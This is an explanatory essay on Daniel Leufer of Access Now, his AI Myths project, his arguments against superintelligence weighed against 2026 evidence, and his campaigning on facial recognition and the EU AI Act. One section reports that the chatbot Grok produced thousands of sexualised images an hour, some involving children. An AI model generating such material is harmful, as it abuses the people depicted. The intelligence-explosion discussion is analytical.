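# Daniel Leufer on AI Myths, Fundamental Rights and the EU AI Act

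## The AI Myths website and its case against superintelligence

Daniel Leufer is a philosopher by training and a senior policy analyst at Access Now, an international non-profit that campaigns for human rights online. He works in its Brussels office and leads its policy on emerging technologies. Access Now lobbies governments and companies, runs a security helpline for activists and journalists, and organises RightsCon, a large conference on digital rights. According to his Access Now staff profile, *Daniel Leufer*, he holds a doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium and sits on an OECD expert group on the future of AI. Much of his work is done jointly with others. For example, the profile lists a June 2026 appeal by Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals against the use of AI in the military "kill chain".

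Most of his policy work concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which a system's risk category determines the duties attached to it. Article 5 bans the practices in the highest category, sometimes with exceptions. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, may go on the market if their makers manage the risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Chatbots and image generators are subject to disclosure rules, and most other software faces almost no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. The Council, where national ministers sit, agreed its position in December 2022, and the directly elected European Parliament agreed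 its own in June 2023. Parliament and Council then negotiated a common text, with the Commission taking part, and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the AI Omnibus, has since delayed parts of it.

Leufer came to this field through AI Myths, a project about language that he worked on during a Mozilla Open Web Fellowship from October 2019 to July 2020. The Ford Foundation and Mozilla ran the fellowship together, and Access Now hosted him. The idea dated from a few months earlier, when he joined a problem-solving session at RightsCon 2019 in Tunis with people from civil society, international institutions, governments and companies, as Leufer (2020) recalled in *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?* The group listed the most insidious misconceptions about AI. Leufer then surveyed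 people, asking them to rank the candidates and propose others, and chose the final eight based on the results and further consultation, according to AI Myths' *The project*.

In his call for survey answers, which the Mozilla Foundation published, Leufer explained why hype deserved a policy analyst's time. People usually blame AI's opacity on inscrutable neural networks or trade secrets, and Leufer added that the way people talk about AI is a more mundane cause. He suggested that officials might be less keen on "optimising" social services with AI if the proposal were described as firing case workers and buying expensive software that finds correlations.

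The site went live on 29 July 2020, during the online RightsCon, according to AI Myths' *News*. Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now guided the project from the start, Alexa Steinbrück and Zuzana Liptakova worked on it as developer and designer, and two Harvard law students, Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, drafted most of the page on regulation. Leufer ran the project and accepted responsibility for any remaining faults, so it is fair to treat the pages without a named writer as his.

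### The eight myths

*AI Myths*, the Mozilla Foundation's launch post, summarises the three myths that concern words and pictures. One is that AI has agency. Headlines credit "AI" with fighting climate change, which hides the people who build and use the software and lets them escape blame when it does harm. The site offered a widget that replaced "AI" in such headlines with phrases like "unelected people who hide behind a smokescreen of technology". Another myth is that AI looks like a shiny humanoid robot, often a sexualised one, though most articles illustrated this way are about ordinary machine-learning software. The third is that the term AI has a clear meaning. Leufer recommended using narrower names such as "machine learning".

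Two more myths concern what the technology can do, and Leufer's responses to them anticipate his later policy positions. AI Myths' *AI can solve any problem* disputes the claim in its title, using a classification from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Perception tasks, such as transcribing speech, have a checkable answer, and more data helps. Tasks of judgement, such as picking out good literature, have no agreed answer for a machine to learn. Predicting social outcomes, such as who will reoffend, also involves disputed criteria, and the future is unknown as well. Leufer's best evidence was a competition in which researchers had almost 13,000 data points on each of more than 4,000 families and tried to predict how their lives would turn out. The most advanced methods barely beat an old statistical technique that used four data points, and no method predicted well. That result has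 arguably held up better than anything else on the site, because a stronger model cannot recover information that isn't in the data.

On the same page, Leufer argued that a face-matching system could be unethical or unlawful even if it were extremely accurate. He also listed dubious attempts to read criminality or emotion from faces. In Brussels, he later opposed emotion recognition, AI that claims to infer feelings or intentions from bodily signals.

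Leufer treats the belief that AI can be objective or unbiased in the same way. AI Myths' *AI can be objective/unbiased* describes three ways bias enters a system: skewed data, missing data and bad proxies. The clearest example is an American hospital algorithm that used past spending on care as a proxy for sickness. Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra care. Researchers calculated that their share would have been 46.5% without the bias. Leufer did not think fixing such errors was enough, because a perfectly fair facial recognition system would still serve a racist police department.

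The last two myths before superintelligence are explicitly about law. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* rejects voluntary principles as a substitute for regulation, partly because companies can sign them without giving anything up and partly because weighing benefits against harms raises the question of whose benefits count. Human rights instead start from the premise that certain harms are unacceptable whatever the gain. Leufer therefore called for red lines, and he named biometric surveillance and predictive policing as uses that governments should stop. He took nearly the same programme into the AI Act negotiations, including the campaign against facial recognition in public spaces.

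Jang argued in *We can't regulate AI* that legislators could draw such lines for a technology they did not understand, because they can regulate its effects. In 1887, for example, the US Congress required "reasonable and just" railroad fares without understanding steam engines. Mueller, who wrote the other half of the page, disputed the related belief that regulation kills innovation and questioned whether innovation is always worth saving. Leufer edited both halves, but the arguments are Jang's and Mueller's.

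In 2020 the technology news site ZDNet predicted that the project would fail. Its writer argued that most people have no idea what AI is, so myths fill the gap, and removing the myths leaves people with nothing. The opening statement of AI Myths says that misunderstandings make AI opaque. ZDNet's writer thought Leufer had cause and effect backwards. In the writer's view, the field was already opaque because scientists, companies and journalists had never explained how a computer program estimates a probability, and the myths grew out of this ignorance.

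This objection has some merit. Leufer consulted technologists, lawyers and designers, but nothing on the site indicates that he asked ordinary people what they believed. However, myths and opacity can each cause the other, and Leufer claimed only that myths "contribute" to opacity. He also described his readers as civil society organisations and others who have to deal with AI in their work. A campaigner responding to a vendor's claim that its product can detect emotions needs evidence against that claim more than an explanation of gradient descent.

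### The case against superintelligence

The eighth myth on the AI Myths website is *Superintelligence is coming soon*. In its introduction, Leufer objected when people treated the present harms of AI as minor next to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). He did not object to science fiction. He turned his complaint into an attack on existential-risk advocacy in 2024, but in 2020 his main target was the idea of superintelligence itself.

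Leufer began with definitions. If superintelligence means exceeding human ability, then a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic, and a sniffer dog is superintelligent at catching drug smugglers. This is correct, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the same point, as Leufer acknowledged, and had defined superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. Leufer's examples count against careless uses of the term but not against Bostrom's definition.

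So the argument moves to whether anything general exists. General AI, in Leufer's account, could do or learn to do any task that a human can. Narrow AI does one task, is typically useless for any other, and fails after even a minor change in the rules. He held that only the narrow kind existed and that nobody was close to the general kind. Bostrom's routes to superintelligence, he added, all required enormous advances such as whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software. (Bostrom's book also treats ordinary AI research as a route of its own.)

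This was a reasonable description of nearly every system in use in July 2020, although OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training, two months earlier. It is no longer true, and some of the best evidence comes from a test devised by François Chollet, the machine-learning researcher Leufer relies on most, whose arguments fill the second half of the page. Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system copes with problems it has never seen. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system into small game-like environments without instructions, where it must explore, work out the goal, model the rules and plan. Humans can solve all of these environments. The leading models scored under 1% at the launch in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests.

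Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with an adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score.

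In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He may be right, since learning to play unfamiliar games does not amount to learning any task a human can do. But Leufer's page offered only two categories, and a system that works out new rules faster than most people does not fit the narrow one. Leufer's description of brittleness, in which a small change of rules defeats the machine, does not hold for the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

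Leufer next criticized the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that a machine would pass a valid Turing test by 2029 and thereby reach human-level intelligence. In the test, a human judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Leufer called the inference nonsense because a program that passed would most likely be one built to excel at the narrow task of deceiving a judge. He was right that fooling a judge in conversation does not establish general ability, but his forecast about the kind of program that would pass has not held up. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran such a test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, but OpenAI had built it as a general-purpose assistant.

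Chollet made the deeper objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, where he argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a problem. An octopus's mind is specialised in being an octopus, as a human's is in being human, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail. Because ability also depends on body, culture and tools, he argued, a superhuman brain in an ordinary human life would achieve little more than a clever person does. His evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs do not go on to control their surroundings or solve the major outstanding problems. Leufer applied this argument to a machine with an IQ of 3,000, which he said would have no use for most of its power in a world structured like ours.

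Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the opposing view, replied that same year that the human problem is far more general than the octopus's, which is why humans have walked on the Moon. They disagree about how far a mind shaped by one set of problems can handle others, which is partly an empirical question. Mathematics now provides some evidence against Chollet's view. He had offered the failure to solve major outstanding problems as a sign that raw intelligence achieves little, and AI now solves such problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can do this, but complained that the race to do it damages the real aim of mathematics, which is understanding. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

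The ARC-AGI-3 scores still give Chollet some support. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points when testers changed how it kept track of its own reasoning, so its ability depended on the setup around it. But that setup was easy to provide, and the adapted runs cost less than the standard ones.

Chollet's position has also shifted somewhat since Leufer used it. The 2020 page presents him as rejecting the notion of general intelligence as misleading. ARC Prize now defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and presents its tests as a measure of the remaining gap. Using humans as the yardstick keeps something of his older view, but a machine could reach this goal. In a much-repeated remark from 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, a complaint about the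 industry's fixation on language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark in October. It predates the Astra results, and it makes sense only if general intelligence is achievable.

### Exponential friction

Kurzweil's other prediction was the Singularity, around 2045, when humans would merge with their machines and multiply their intelligence. Leufer connected it to an older argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave humanity behind.

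Chollet argued, and Leufer agreed, that this loop has been running for centuries. People design AI with the help of improving computers, libraries and colleagues, yet this has not led to runaway progress. In Chollet's view, brains "were never a significant bottleneck", so better brains would not change the pattern. Any gain in one part of the process meets resistance from the rest: "Exponential progress, meet exponential friction." Leufer applied the point to politics, arguing that a lack of computing power is not why inequality and climate change persist. He expected machine learning to bring large but gradual improvements.

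Within AI research, the evidence from 2026 is mixed, but it has moved against him. In November OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The figure covers only one company and does not show the cause, since a few good ideas from human researchers could produce the same curve as many AI systems doing research.

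Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development addresses the cause more directly. The company estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the share of work Claude led does not measure speed.

Google DeepMind had the opposite experience, at least until the autumn. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its progress although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed human steering or contributions, and the laboratory credited an unusually strong model to extra computing power and organisational investment. This is much like the friction Chollet described, since one input became easier to obtain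 but the others still limited progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, as *The News International* reported. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it suggests that the October finding may not hold for long.

This evidence weakens the claim that brainpower was never a significant bottleneck, though it doesn't demonstrate an intelligence explosion. If machines now lead a quarter of the research at one leading company, the supply of capable researchers was probably a constraint. It remains unclear how much the remaining constraints, such as chips and the time experiments take, will hold progress back.

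Friction looks much stronger outside the laboratories. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", and estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%. Systems that can settle famous mathematical problems have yet to change the economy much, which is roughly what Leufer expected. Mathematics may be the field with the least friction, since a proof needs no permits or customers. Good's argument, though, requires machines that improve machines, and slow adoption in offices and hospitals is no obstacle to that.

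Leufer ended by conceding that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence, because an unprecedented technological leap might surprise the sceptics. He weakened the concession by listing that possibility alongside two jokes, a hidden superintelligence that is already playing the stock market and an alien one on its way to destroy us. None of the three can be ruled out, but only the technological leap was something that laboratories were spending money to bring about, and a reader in 2020 needed some estimate of how likely it was, which the page doesn't give.

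## The campaign to ban biometric surveillance

On the AI Myths website, Leufer had already said that governments should stop biometric surveillance. That demand became central to Access Now's work on the AI Act. It mainly targeted remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. This is commonly called facial recognition, although it can also use gait or voice. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the owner takes part and the phone compares the face with only one stored record.

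### From camera to watchlist

In a live system, software finds each face in the video and crops it. A neural network turns the cropped image into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The system then scores how similar each passer-by's template is to the templates police have made from photographs of everyone on a watchlist. If a score passes a threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person. A retrospective system does the same with stored footage, hours or years later.

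A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people on the list. In a large crowd, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose 50,000 people pass the cameras at a festival and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others. Police get nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85% of the alerts point to the wrong person. At an error rate of one in 10,000, there would be about five false alerts, and most alerts would be correct.

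Objections based on errors therefore weaken as the software improves. In *The EU AI Act Part 1*, a February 2024 episode of The Good Robot podcast that also featured his colleague Caterina Rodelli, Leufer gave an objection that does not depend on errors. Opponents of a ban call it extreme regulation. Leufer replied that the technology was extreme, because the power to pick anyone on a watchlist out of a street undermines safeguards people already have. A government that waits to see how the technology develops lets those safeguards disappear.

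Practical limits on the police were the main safeguard of anonymity in a crowd. Police could always follow a suspect or ask a passer-by for papers, but each identification took an officer's time, so nearly everyone stayed anonymous. With a perfect system, police at the imaginary festival would receive ten correct alerts, but the cameras would also have checked 49,990 people whom nobody was looking for. Even if anonymity was only a by-product of limited police resources, and nobody has a right to inefficient policing, freedom of assembly has relied on it, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home.

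### From the leaks to the final deal

Leaks gave campaigners an early hint that some Commission officials shared their view, which was support they could build on. Leufer recalled on the podcast that a leaked draft of the white paper that preceded the Act discussed a ban on facial recognition, and that someone inside had wanted the public to see this because the published version would leave the ban out. A draft of the Act leaked in the same way.

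The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained four bans. Three covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities. The fourth covered live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, including missing children; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

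In its submission that August, Access Now (2021) argued that these exceptions made the fourth ban almost useless. It called the distinction between live and retrospective identification "all but meaningless" for fundamental rights. The ban would not have covered Clearview AI, perhaps the most notorious vendor, because the company offered only retrospective identification. Nor would it have covered shops and private security firms, which it did not mention. Access Now therefore backed a proposal from the EU's data protection authorities to ban all automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose. The submission has no named author, but Fanny Hidvégi, then the organisation's policy director, said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now* that Leufer was handling the file.

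The Act affected policing, migration, disability and many other areas, and Leufer feared that specialist organisations would each lobby only on their own issues. Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, began building a coalition. Leufer gave much of the credit to EDRi's Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska. Members included AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, and the European Disability Forum. In November 2021 more than 110 organisations signed a joint statement. Access Now's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights* reported that they asked for a longer list of prohibited practices, a way to update it and individual rights to redress. Leufer said in the same release that their recommendations would make the Act "a world-leading piece of legislation".

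Parliament adopted much of this programme. Its June 2023 position removed the police exceptions for live identification and allowed retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. It added bans on predictive policing, face scraping, sensitive kinds of biometric categorisation, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. Access Now welcomed the vote but noted in its headline that the protection was "not for migrant people at the borders". Rodelli explained on the podcast that the position lacked bans on profiling people in migration procedures and on forecasting tools.

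According to Rodelli, national governments in the Council wanted far fewer bans. In the December 2023 deal, they won back much of what Parliament had removed. When Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, Access Now called the Act "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement".

### Emotion recognition and autism

The coalition changed minds most clearly on emotion recognition. The 2021 proposal mostly required operators to tell people that such a system was in use. Access Now replied that telling people would not address the main harm. It cited a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who concluded that the science could not support products marketed as able to read emotions from faces. It also cited a study by Lauren Rhue in which such systems assigned more negative emotions to Black people. If police detain someone whom software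 has labelled aggressive, that person suffers the consequences whether or not the label is right. Even a system that worked would intrude on freedom of thought.

According to Leufer, policymakers kept telling the campaigners that autistic people needed emotion recognition technology to help them recognise emotions. The coalition was already in contact with the European Disability Forum, and through it spoke to members representing autistic people. They said that they did not need the technology and considered the idea deeply ableist, because it assumed that autistic people express emotion wrongly and should adapt to everyone else. Their answer was consistent with earlier work by the researcher Os Keyes.

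The coalition revised its position with their help and took it to policymakers. Some of those involved spoke at a hearing within one of Parliament's political groups. The group "completely came around", Leufer said, and the resistance stopped. He blamed industry for the original story.

This is a campaigner's account of his own success. Representative organisations cannot speak for every autistic person, and some autistic people might want such an aid. But lawmakers had been citing autistic people's needs without asking them, and the coalition corrected that. The final ban also doesn't affect the case that policymakers raised, because it covers only workplaces and education. An autistic adult may still use an emotion-reading app among friends.

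### What Article 5 bans

The table compares Access Now's demands of August 2021 with the rules that Parliament and Council finally adopted.

| Practice | Demand in 2021 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for all users and purposes | Ban for police only, with three exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | Same ban as for live use | No ban; high-risk duties |
| Emotion recognition | Ban everywhere, including in health care | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
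| Biometric categorisation | Ban on inferring any trait that bodily data cannot settle, such as gender identity, politics or migration status | Ban on inferring a person's race, religion or philosophical convictions, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life; exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some police uses |
| Predictive policing | Ban, including on predicting reoffending | Ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits; software may support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
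| Face scraping | Ban on large-scale identification online | Ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV |
| Migration and borders | Ban on a range of uses | No specific ban |
| Future bans | Criteria, and a procedure for adding practices | Yearly review by the Commission; additions need new legislation |

Article 5 covers most of the subjects Access Now raised, but usually with a much smaller scope. For example, it still allows predictive policing software that forecasts crime by neighbourhood, and scores that combine profiling with other evidence. Access Now had more success on a technical point, the definition of biometric data. The 2021 draft limited the term to data that can identify a unique person, and Access Now warned that a company could escape the rules by using gait or heart rate. The final definition drops the identification requirement.

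The three exceptions for live identification changed only a little. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to look for suspects in serious crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an unofficial guide to the Act, puts the threshold for the last exception at four years' imprisonment or more, up from three in the proposal.

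A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass a law allowing their use. Police then need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use, though in urgent cases they may start without it and apply within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, within limits of time and place. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

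The rules are looser for retrospective searches. Police looking for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify an unknown suspect based on verifiable facts. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person are unlawful. The AI Omnibus has postponed these rules to December 2027 because they are part of the high-risk duties.

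The list of banned practices protects migrants least. Authorities may use emotion recognition in asylum interviews and at borders, subject to the duties for high-risk systems, although Parliament had voted to ban it there. The Act's preamble also excludes border control areas from the meaning of "publicly accessible spaces", so the ban on live identification does not apply in them. Rodelli objected to the assumption behind such choices, that legislators may decide who is at risk and who deserves protection.

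### The case for police use

The exceptions cover uses that governments wanted to keep. No officer can memorise thousands of faces, and a camera network at railway stations might find an abducted child or a fugitive bomber within minutes. The watchlist could contain a single face, and the system could delete every template that did not match. On this view, a complete ban would sacrifice a child's life to protect travellers' anonymity.

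Access Now's reply drew on the data protection authorities, who had warned that the number of suspects will almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous use. Access Now added that police can switch on a system in an emergency only if it is already installed. People who know this lose their expectation of anonymity even when the system is off.

The first point is persuasive against the exception for suspects, since somebody is always wanted for a serious crime. It is weaker against the search for one missing child, which is rare and comes to an end. The point about installed cameras applies to both, but the submission asserted the chilling effect without measuring it, so it is hard to say how much freedom the public loses for a faster search. On paper, the final conditions deal with continuous use fairly well, but they don't address the cameras themselves.

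### The bans in force

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding. Each case needs its own assessment. The emotion recognition ban is narrow. In one of the guidelines' examples, a call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice but may track its customers'. The Act's penalty rules only took effect in August 2025, so for the first six months a company that broke a ban faced no fine under the Act.

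Hungary soon showed how weak the distinction between live and retrospective identification was. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law, aimed at Budapest Pride, that let authorities ban such marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march is a petty offence punishable by a fine, so none of the three exceptions could justify live identification. But if police compare photographs after the march, Article 5 does not apply. The Commission's guidelines generally treat identification as no longer live once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Data protection law and the EU Charter still limit what the police may do. But as Access Now argued in 2021, whether police identify people immediately or a week later makes little difference to someone deciding whether to march.

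### The bans added in 2026

The EU first expanded Article 5, the AI Act's list of banned practices, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. By early January 2026, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Euronews (2026). That month, 57 members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission for a ban, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the Act, and its proposal contained no new bans. The Council and Parliament each added a ban in 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

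*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, for example for criminal investigations or safety testing.

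A provider breaks the law if it designs a system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

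Access Now had already pointed out in its 2021 submission that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fake does not undo the damage to the woman it depicts. Yet in June 2026 it joined eight other organisations in opposing the way legislators had added the bans. Their joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), called the harms "real and severe" but objected on three grounds.

The first was about procedure. Article 112 of the Act provides for a yearly review of the prohibited practices, and the coalition wanted the Commission to use it and properly consult the people affected. Instead, the bans went into a supposedly technical bill that also weakened other safeguards. The organisations feared that a popular ban would make the whole package look protective. Their complaint about the evidence and the consultation is fair, but the yearly review cannot add a ban by itself. Parliament and Council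 would have had to pass a law anyway, and victims had good reason to want one quickly.

The paper also argued that broad wording could affect sex workers, sexual health information and general-purpose models that outsiders manage to misuse. It objected that the ban focused on body parts and identifiability when the real issue was consent. The final text addresses much of this criticism by making consent decisive and requiring general-purpose providers to have reasonable rather than perfect safeguards. It is still unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "reasonable", and a cautious company may well block lawful material to be safe.

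The coalition was not entirely united on the substance. AlgorithmWatch, which signed the joint paper, had told legislators two months earlier that it "strongly" supported adding the deepfake ban, because existing EU law mainly addressed the spread of such images on platforms. AlgorithmWatch (2026) discussed the ban itself, so its position is compatible with the joint paper's but differs noticeably in emphasis.

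The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that legislators reopened Article 5 but did not close its older gaps. Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and European companies may still export systems that they cannot legally sell at home. The paper attributed this to a "selective recognition of harms", in which attention from politicians and the media determines who gets protection. The timing supports that explanation, since the Grok scandal led to a ban in under a year, while the coalition had been asking for bans at the border since 2021.

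## His objection to the risk-based design of the AI Act

Beyond the bans in Article 5, Leufer objected to the AI Act's whole risk-based approach. He favoured a rights-based approach, in which regulation gives people rights however risky or trivial the use of AI. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021) made this argument, using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its model. Access Now published it on 17 February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the Act, and EDRi republished it in March.

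### Rights in every case

The GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data from any organisation that processes it, and have mistakes corrected. This applies to a shop with a loyalty card as much as to a credit agency. Leufer said on The Good Robot that the AI Act places requirements on developers and users of AI only when a system falls into a certain risk category. He blamed years of industry lobbying against the GDPR, which he thought had destroyed the Commission's confidence to pass another law like it.

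Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé accepted that risk assessment is useful when a company examines its own operations, because a firm that tolerates too much downtime loses its own money. But when a product puts other people's rights at risk, the company gains from the product and has a reason to play the danger down. They also doubted that anyone could reliably sort systems by risk in advance. For example, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph is widespread and usually considered trivial, yet it systematically misgenders trans people. On the podcast, Leufer added that harm depends on context, and that several harmless-looking systems and data sets can do damage in combination.

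The three instead proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every application, in both the public and private sectors. Anyone who wanted to develop or use a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. Risk could then help determine what should follow from the assessment. The requirement would also have covered spell-checkers and stock forecasts, and the three did not explain how much paperwork such cases would need.

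After the Act's adoption, Leufer returned to the subject with Hidvegi in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024), an article for the UCLA Law Review's online edition. They argued that the move away from the GDPR's model undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights, and they expected the damage to spread through the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of other jurisdictions to copy EU laws.

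On the podcast, Leufer said that everything outside the high-risk list "gets off scot free". This is too strong, because the Act has some disclosure rules for other systems, and the GDPR and discrimination law still apply to them. People whose data these systems process keep all the GDPR rights that Leufer admires. His objection is better understood as a claim about what the AI Act adds to these laws, which is very little for most systems.

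### A recruitment tool under Article 6(3)

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and copies each applicant's qualifications, employers and dates into a table for a recruiter. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and one entry covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications. The tool therefore starts out as high-risk.

Article 6(3) offers a way out for a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

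- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The CV reader could plausibly meet the first or the last. Its provider must write down this assessment before selling the tool and show it to national authorities on request. Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register itself and the tool in an EU database, but it can then skip the high-risk duties. Job applicants lose the right to an explanation, because Article 86 grants it only for certain significant decisions that relied on a high-risk system. Leufer objects to making rights depend on a risk category in this way.

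A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk and can't use the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Software that scores or ranks applicants is therefore high-risk, even if its provider thinks the risk is low.

The CV reader could cause the kind of combined harm that Leufer had in mind. It only copies details from CVs into a table, but suppose it fails to recognise many foreign degrees and leaves those cells blank. If the recruiter then sorts the table by degree and interviews the top twenty, the applicants with blank cells miss out. Neither step looks dangerous alone, and the provider may have claimed the exemption in good faith. A regulator could reply that the tool did influence the outcome and so never qualified for the exemption,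 but would first have to discover the problem.

Leufer said on the podcast that he first saw the exemption as an amendment in Parliament that let companies decide for themselves whether a listed system really posed a risk. He thought it "such a joke that it could never possibly pass". He called it Article 6(2), but it is Article 6(3) in the adopted law. By his account, Parliament's own legal service advised that the provision was unworkable, destroyed legal certainty and created dangerous loopholes. Someone leaked the opinion, but the negotiators kept the exemption. Some told him they had no mandate to remove it because both Parliament's text and the Council's contained a version of it.

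That is one participant's summary of a confidential document. The adopted text is also stricter than the amendment he described. Besides the four conditions and the profiling rule, it lets authorities reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Still, the provider classifies the system first, and that classification stands unless an authority investigates.

### The register and the AI Omnibus

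The EU database matters for that reason. Leufer called transparency a minimum first step, because people can hardly contest a system they don't know about. The database is public for most listed uses, including recruitment, but Article 49(4) puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. When a police system escapes the high-risk category, the provider must still make an entry, although Rodelli said on the podcast that there will be "no trace whatsoever". The public cannot read that entry, and it doesn't have to state which of the four conditions the provider relied on.

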